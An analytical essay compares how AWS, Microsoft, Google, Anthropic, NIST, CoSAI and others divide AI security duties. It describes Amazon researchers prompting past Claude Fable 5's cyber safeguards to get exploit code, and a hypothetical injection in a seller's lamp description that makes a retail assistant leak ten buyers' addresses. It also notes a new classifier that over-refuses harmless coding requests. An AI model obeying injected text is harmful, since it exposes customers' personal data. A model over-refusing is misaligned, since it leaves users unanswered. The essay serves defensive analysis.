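Ryland's slide of the matrix lists an Amazon product at every scope. Scope 1 has PartyRock, a public tool for making small AI apps, and scope 2 has the coding assistant CodeWhisperer. Scope 3 has Bedrock's hosted models, scope 4 has its customised ones, and scope 5 has Amazon's own Titan. Amazon has also published a safety framework for the frontier models it develops.

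Amazon is both the cloud provider and the model provider for a retailer that builds on Titan through Bedrock. If the retailer buys a finished application such as CodeWhisperer, Amazon is also the application vendor. The practical advantage of a single supplier is that the retailer doesn't have to work out which company missed a problem.

However, Bedrock's isolation matters much less with Titan, because AWS promises not to pass prompts to third-party model providers and Titan doesn't have one. The retailer still has AWS's separate promise not to train any Bedrock model on its prompts and outputs, but it has to trust the same company to run the service and not to use the data. It also loses the chance that one supplier will find the other's mistakes, as Amazon did with Claude Fable 5.

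### The return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what happened. Anthropic released the model on 9 June with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Amazon researchers found a way to bypass those safeguards through prompting and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

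Anthropic considers the bypass minor because weaker models found the same vulnerabilities in its tests. But it still trained a new classifier, a small AI system that blocks risky requests, and says this stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, then announced the model's return to Bedrock. She wrote that AWS's team of AI testers had worked with Anthropic to improve the protections. She added that AWS considers its responsibilities to customers and "to the Internet and society as a whole".

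That sentence goes beyond the shared-responsibility model, which divides the work of protecting the customer's systems and data. Here the people at risk are outsiders whose software an attacker, possibly a customer, might break into. These outsiders have no contract with AWS or Anthropic, and Ryland's six roles don't include them.

It still makes sense to divide the work according to what each party controls. Anthropic can retrain the classifiers, AWS can test the model and cut off abusive accounts, and the customer can watch its own users. Herzog accepts a responsibility to outsiders but doesn't specify what AWS must do about it. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how much a bypass adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily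 others could find it. The scale should help the companies decide how quickly to act, but it doesn't divide the repairs between model provider and host.

The episode also added to customers' duties. A retailer that had moved its assistant to Fable 5 on launch day would have lost access to the model three days later, so it needed a second model ready, which falls under AWS's resilience heading. It also has to plan for refusals, which AWS's documentation describes as materially more common than on earlier Claude models. Herzog wrote that blocked requests go automatically to an older model, Opus 4.8, but according to the documentation, the customer's application must handle the refusal. If the retailer's application doesn't, a shopper with an innocent question about router security might get no answer.

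### Sorting agents by what they may do

An assistant that only answers questions and one that issues refunds can use the same hosted model, so ownership doesn't distinguish them. In 2025, Aaron Brown and Matt Saner added a second matrix, this one for agents, in AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*. It sorts systems by agency (the actions a system may take) and autonomy (how far it acts without a person).

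The four agency scopes are unrelated to the five ownership scopes, despite the shared numbering. At scope 1, "no agency", the retailer's agent can read an order and notify a worker that a refund is due. At scope 2, "prescribed agency", it prepares the refund and waits for approval. At scope 3, "supervised agency", a shopper's request starts the agent, which then pays the refund by itself. At scope 4, "full agency", it detects a late parcel and refunds the shopper before anyone asks.

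Brown and Saner list controls for each scope under six headings: identity, memory and data, logging, controls on the agent and model, limits on action, and the coordination of tools. Memory is a new concern since the first matrix. If an agent remembers earlier conversations, an attacker can plant a false returns policy in one and affect later shoppers. As the agent gains autonomy, people move from approving single refunds to auditing its record and maintaining its limits. Like the April post, their matrix doesn't divide these duties between companies.

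Their scheme is flawed because its four scopes raise agency and autonomy together, from none to limited, high and full. They define the two separately and even mention an agent that can take many actions but needs approval for each, yet that agent has no clear place in the scheme. A retailer might well want an agent that can change orders, addresses and refunds, but only with a worker's consent. That retailer would do better to rate agency and autonomy separately and set permissions first, because permissions still limit the damage when a tired worker approves the wrong request.

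## How other vendors and standards bodies divide the duties

AWS had published no shared-responsibility model for AI by May 2026, according to the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), one of the industry groups in which Ryland represented Amazon. This is slightly harsh, because two AWS authors had already marked which parts of an AI system the customer controls, although they treated everyone else as a single provider. Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and several industry and standards bodies have divided the duties in other ways.

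A data leak is a good test of these divisions. Suppose the outside seller's description of the lamp now includes an instruction for the retailer's assistant to list the last ten buyers and their addresses. The retailer built the assistant on another company's model, which the retailer's cloud provider hosts, and let the assistant search the whole order database. A shopper asks whether the lamp is dimmable, and the reply includes the ten buyers' addresses.

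### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft divides an AI application into three layers. The platform layer runs the model and filters its inputs and outputs. The application layer connects the model to data and users, and the usage layer covers what people do with it. Security duties generally fall to whoever performs the tasks in a layer.

How duties are divided between provider and customer depends on the kind of service. A customer of Copilot, Microsoft's ready-made assistant, manages how its staff use the service and protects the data they put in. According to a Microsoft e-book, a customer that builds on a managed AI service must also secure its own application, and one that brings its own model to rented infrastructure must secure the model too. This approach extends the cloud shared-responsibility model to new layers but still divides duties between only two parties, the provider and the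 customer, so a retailer that uses a third company's model can't tell from it whether the host or the model provider should deal with a weakness in the model.

In addition to handling its own layers, Microsoft offers filters that customers can add to their applications. It also advises companies to start with finished products such as Copilot and to build their own only when those fall short. This approach reduces the customer's work, but it also benefits Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

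Google Cloud calls its approach "shared fate". Schadler and Popova-Jones (2023), in *From turnkey to custom*, describe this as a continuing partnership that goes beyond shared responsibility. They set out four scenarios according to how much control the customer has over the model, and compare them to building a house from scratch, adapting an existing design, furnishing a ready-built house and moving into one that is already furnished. In reverse order, the scenarios nearly match the five scopes AWS published two days later, except that AWS separates consumer applications from business ones.

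Google offers more help than the older model requires. Schadler and Popova-Jones mention tools for each scenario, advice from Google's security team and indemnities for generative AI, which are promises to cover certain losses. They don't promise that Google will pay for a leak. The retailer is building its assistant on a ready-made model, so it has to match the assistant to the model's documented uses and limits, test it thoroughly and keep monitoring it. Google supports other companies' models but, like Microsoft, gives their makers no separate share of the duties.

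### Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum

In a filing to NIST on 9 March, Anthropic (2026), a model provider, described four layers that determine what an agent can do: the model, its tools, the harness and the environment. The harness is the software that keeps the model working through a task and passes its requests to the tools. The environment sets the outer limits on the agent's access to files and the network.

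The filing divides the work between developers, who make models, and deployers, who put agents into use. Developers have to make their models more resistant to prompt injection. Deployers have to isolate the agent, limit its permissions, check inputs and outputs, watch for odd behaviour and keep logs. How much they have to do depends on what the agent can reach, so the retailer's duties grow with every database it connects, even if the model and the hosting service stay the same.

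Anthropic argues that the harness and the environment affect how much damage a successful attack does more than the model does, and that no model will ever be perfectly robust. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection* reports a similar warning from a government body that sells no models. Anthropic's argument is sound, but it also suits the company because it leaves most of the work to whoever runs the environment. Anthropic does run some environments itself, in its own products, and maintains a reviewed directory of tools that customers can connect to Claude.

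The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* begins with three parties: developers, deployers and users. It later adds suppliers of tools and harnesses, and outsiders such as merchants whose sites an agent visits. The brief recommends tailoring security guidance to the layers each party controls. Its list of deployers' practices matches Anthropic's almost word for word, so the two documents shouldn't count as independent support for each other. The brief suggests, but does not require, that developers collaborate with other parties on safeguards further down the chain.

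The brief also passes on a useful test of an agent's risk, which rises sharply when the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. The retailer's assistant does all three, since it reads orders and sellers' descriptions and replies to anyone who opens the chat. The retailer could remove the untrusted content by leaving out text that outside sellers wrote, but the assistant would then have less information about their products. The shopper, who is the user here, could not have prevented the leak.

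### NIST and the Coalition for Secure AI

In its July 2024 guide, which followed the workshop where Ryland spoke, NIST names three groups. Model producers develop models, system producers build software on them, and acquirers buy the resulting products or services. The retailer is a system producer because it built its own assistant. NIST expects the groups to share responsibility when several organisations are involved. It suggests that an acquirer sign an agreement stating who performs each task and how each party will show that it has done so. The division of duties therefore depends on the contract. This is flexible but favours whoever has more bargaining power, and an ordinary retailer is unlikely to get special terms from a large cloud provider.

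The guide covers development and excludes deployment and operation, so it helps little once the assistant is running. Ryland had said in his slides that people don't need direct access to model weights. NIST similarly recommends allowing only indirect access and suggests considering a ban on all human access. NIST thanks the workshop's speakers without naming them, so Ryland may have influenced this wording, but there is no proof that he did.

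CoSAI's governing board approved its framework on 26 May 2026. The framework extends older three-layer models, including Microsoft's and one that Vishwas Manral proposed for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in July 2023. According to CoSAI, those models don't address who governs training data. The new framework has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform and model provider. The reviewers included staff from Google, Anthropic and Amazon, though CoSAI cautions that the paper may not represent their employers' views. Amazon's reviewer was Jason Garman, whom AWS had scheduled to lead the 2025 conference session with Ryland.

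The main rule of CoSAI's framework is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. The division of duties depends on the type of service, as in Microsoft's model, but also on the agent's autonomy. If a person starts every action, the organisation using the agent is accountable for what it does. Once the agent carries out plans that a person has approved, or acts alone within set limits, accountability for its behaviour passes to the application developer. Near full autonomy, the company that supplies the agent platform shares that accountability. A retailer that buys a refund agent would therefore give up some accountability as the agent became more independent. A retailer that builds its own would keep most of it, because it is also the application developer. AWS's agent matrix uses a similar scale of autonomy, but only to choose controls.

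CoSAI breaks its own rule in places. It has two parties share accountability for the most autonomous agents. In its table of prompts, it marks documents that an application fetches through RAG on a managed platform as "Shared", without naming the parties. The seller's sentence reaches the retailer's assistant in that kind of document.

### Who would be responsible for the leak

CoSAI works through a very similar incident, so the CoSAI row below follows its text. The other rows are inferences from each source's general rules, on the assumption that one company supplies the model, another hosts it and a third runs the shop.

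| Source | Model provider | Cloud provider | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No separate share | Filter harmful inputs and outputs | Secure the application, its data connections and access to them |
| Schadler and Popova-Jones (Google) | No separate share | Supply filters and access tools; document limits | Choose a suitable use, test and monitor |
| Anthropic | Train the model to resist injection | No separate share | Limit permissions, isolate the agent and keep logs |
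| Frontier Model Forum | Keep improving defences against injection | No separate share | Limit permissions, isolate the agent and watch for attacks |
| NIST | Consider such attacks during development | As agreed by contract | Consider such attacks during development; settle the rest by contract |
| CoSAI | Answer for the model's susceptibility and document known weaknesses | Keep customers' systems apart | Add guardrails, restrict data access, classify data and respond to the incident |

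Many of the differences are only in wording. The same retailer can be a deployer, a system producer and an application developer, and Anthropic's environment serves much the same purpose as the security box that Ryland and his co-authors proposed. CoSAI separates the application developer from the organisation that deploys the application, much as Ryland's six roles divide the customer's work, but here the retailer does both.

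Microsoft and Google leave the model provider out of their division of duties, while CoSAI holds it responsible for the model's weakness even if the retailer also made mistakes. CoSAI's position is better because it gives the retailer someone to ask about that weakness. The retailer is still responsible for its own part, since it could have prevented this leak by letting the assistant retrieve only the current shopper's orders.

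CoSAI and AWS also disagree about fine-tuning. AWS treats the fine-tuned version of a model as the customer's, while CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning and the application developer responsible for doing it. AWS's rule would make more sense if the retailer fine-tuned a model on old conversations that contained addresses, because CoSAI's rule could make the model provider answer for data it had never seen.

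None of these schemes deals well with the problem Mallah raised, harm done without breaking any rules. Anthropic describes a hypothetical agent that has no access to the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters it is allowed to read. CoSAI wants companies to ask which layer's controls failed, but in this case it could be that none did. Only the employer could have known that those documents were sensitive in combination, so it is probably responsible for anticipating this kind of harm.

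### The complaint that vendors opt out

The main criticism of these divisions is that vendors can use them to refuse responsibility. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), an opinion article, describes how a company's researchers found ways to steal data through AI tools, exploit AI browsers and corrupt the memories of AI systems. Almost every vendor they contacted replied that it was responsible only for the model and that prompt injection was out of scope. This division is odd, since the model is what follows the injected text. The article doesn't name the vendors or count the reports, and its author's company has an interest in the subject.

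Even for a finished product, Microsoft makes customers responsible for reviewing outputs and working out how rules such as European privacy law apply to their use. A vendor could therefore refuse to fix an injection flaw, and the customer would still have to explain any resulting leak to regulators.

Published policies only partly support the complaint. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors receive reports of security flaws. They took the vendors from product lists by the research firm Gartner, and the policies from websites and platforms that run reward programmes. About 36% of the vendors had no public channel for reports, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Ten policies accepted reports of prompt injection and four excluded them. Three accepted reports of jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety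 rules, and eight excluded them.

Written policies thus omit AI flaws more often than they exclude them. But a policy doesn't show how a vendor handles a particular report, so the researchers in the opinion article may have met refusals that couldn't be predicted from any policy. Vendors that excluded some AI flaws gave Piao and colleagues several reasons, including that the model was behaving as expected, that the report showed no real impact or that nobody could reproduce the result. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised data access accepted reports of it. A researcher reporting a leak of other people's addresses might therefore do better to describe the stolen data than the injection that exposed it.

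Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database, up to December 2024. Most of the incidents concerned content safety, such as harmful output, whereas vendors' policies concentrated on technical flaws. Journalists, users and researchers submit the entries, so the database over-represents failures that outsiders can see. It doesn't show how often the model, the host or the customer's permissions were at fault, so it is a poor basis for deciding where a retailer should spend its security budget.

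People who defend giving the customer a large share of the duties reply that only the customer knows its data and what each user is allowed to see. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, tells companies that build on another firm's model to secure their own application and manage access to it. The defenders' argument is convincing for the retailer's leak, because the model provider can't know which shopper may see which address.

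The reply is much weaker for finished products, and many of the complaints seem to be about those. A company that gives its staff an AI browser can't change how the browser separates web pages from instructions. If a page tricks the browser into sending out an employee's email, the vendor should accept the report even if the customer could have blocked the browser, because the vendor controlled both the model's instructions and the connection to the mailbox.

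Model providers also remain responsible even if models can't be made fully robust. A provider that knows of a permanent weakness can still measure how often attacks succeed and publish the result. CoSAI lists documentation and reports of simulated attacks among the minimum evidence a customer should expect from a model provider. However, Anthropic notes that the field has no standard way to measure agent security, so a retailer can't easily compare one provider's figures with another's.

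### Security duties and legal liability

A division of security work doesn't determine who pays for a failure. CoSAI leaves liability and remedies to law, contracts and company policy, and advises companies to cover them in their contracts with suppliers. A CoSAI post about the framework (2026) cites a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. By the same reasoning, the retailer might have to honour its assistant's promise of a refund, although Air Canada's chatbot gave its wrong answer without anyone injecting an instruction.

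Leaked addresses raise a different legal question, because privacy law has its own roles. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains these roles in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, published in August 2024. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor only follows a controller's instructions. Two organisations that make those decisions together are joint controllers. The roles depend on each organisation's actual influence over the decisions, so a contract that calls a company a processor doesn't necessarily make it one.

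This test of control goes further than the cloud rule because the ICO also asks whether the retailer could understand and influence the decisions built into the model. A developer has often decided much of how the model will handle data before it has any customers, and may not give them enough information to judge the risks. The ICO therefore thinks joint controllership often suits developers and deployers better than the controller-and-processor arrangement many companies prefer. Joint controllers don't need to have equal responsibility, but they must set out who does what.

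In one of the ICO's examples, a company sends customer data to a developer, which fine-tunes a model and runs it in its own cloud for the company. If the company has meaningful influence over these steps, it is the controller and the developer is its processor. If it doesn't, the two may be joint controllers. The developer would need a separate legal basis to train later models on the same data, because that is a new purpose.

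The retailer in the leak is almost certainly a controller, since it decided to use shoppers' orders in its assistant. The model provider's position is less clear. The ICO accepts that a developer may play no part in the processing if it has only produced something that others use. A model provider that never receives the retailer's prompts could argue that it fits this description, so isolating shoppers' data from the provider might also make it harder to hold the provider jointly responsible.

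The ICO presented its analysis as emerging thinking for consultation, and it isn't a court ruling. The ICO (2024) received 16 responses on this question and reported in its full consultation response, published on 10 December, that its position remained the same. The retailer can use a contract to recover some of its losses from a supplier, but the contract can't remove the retailer's duties to the ten people whose addresses it exposed.
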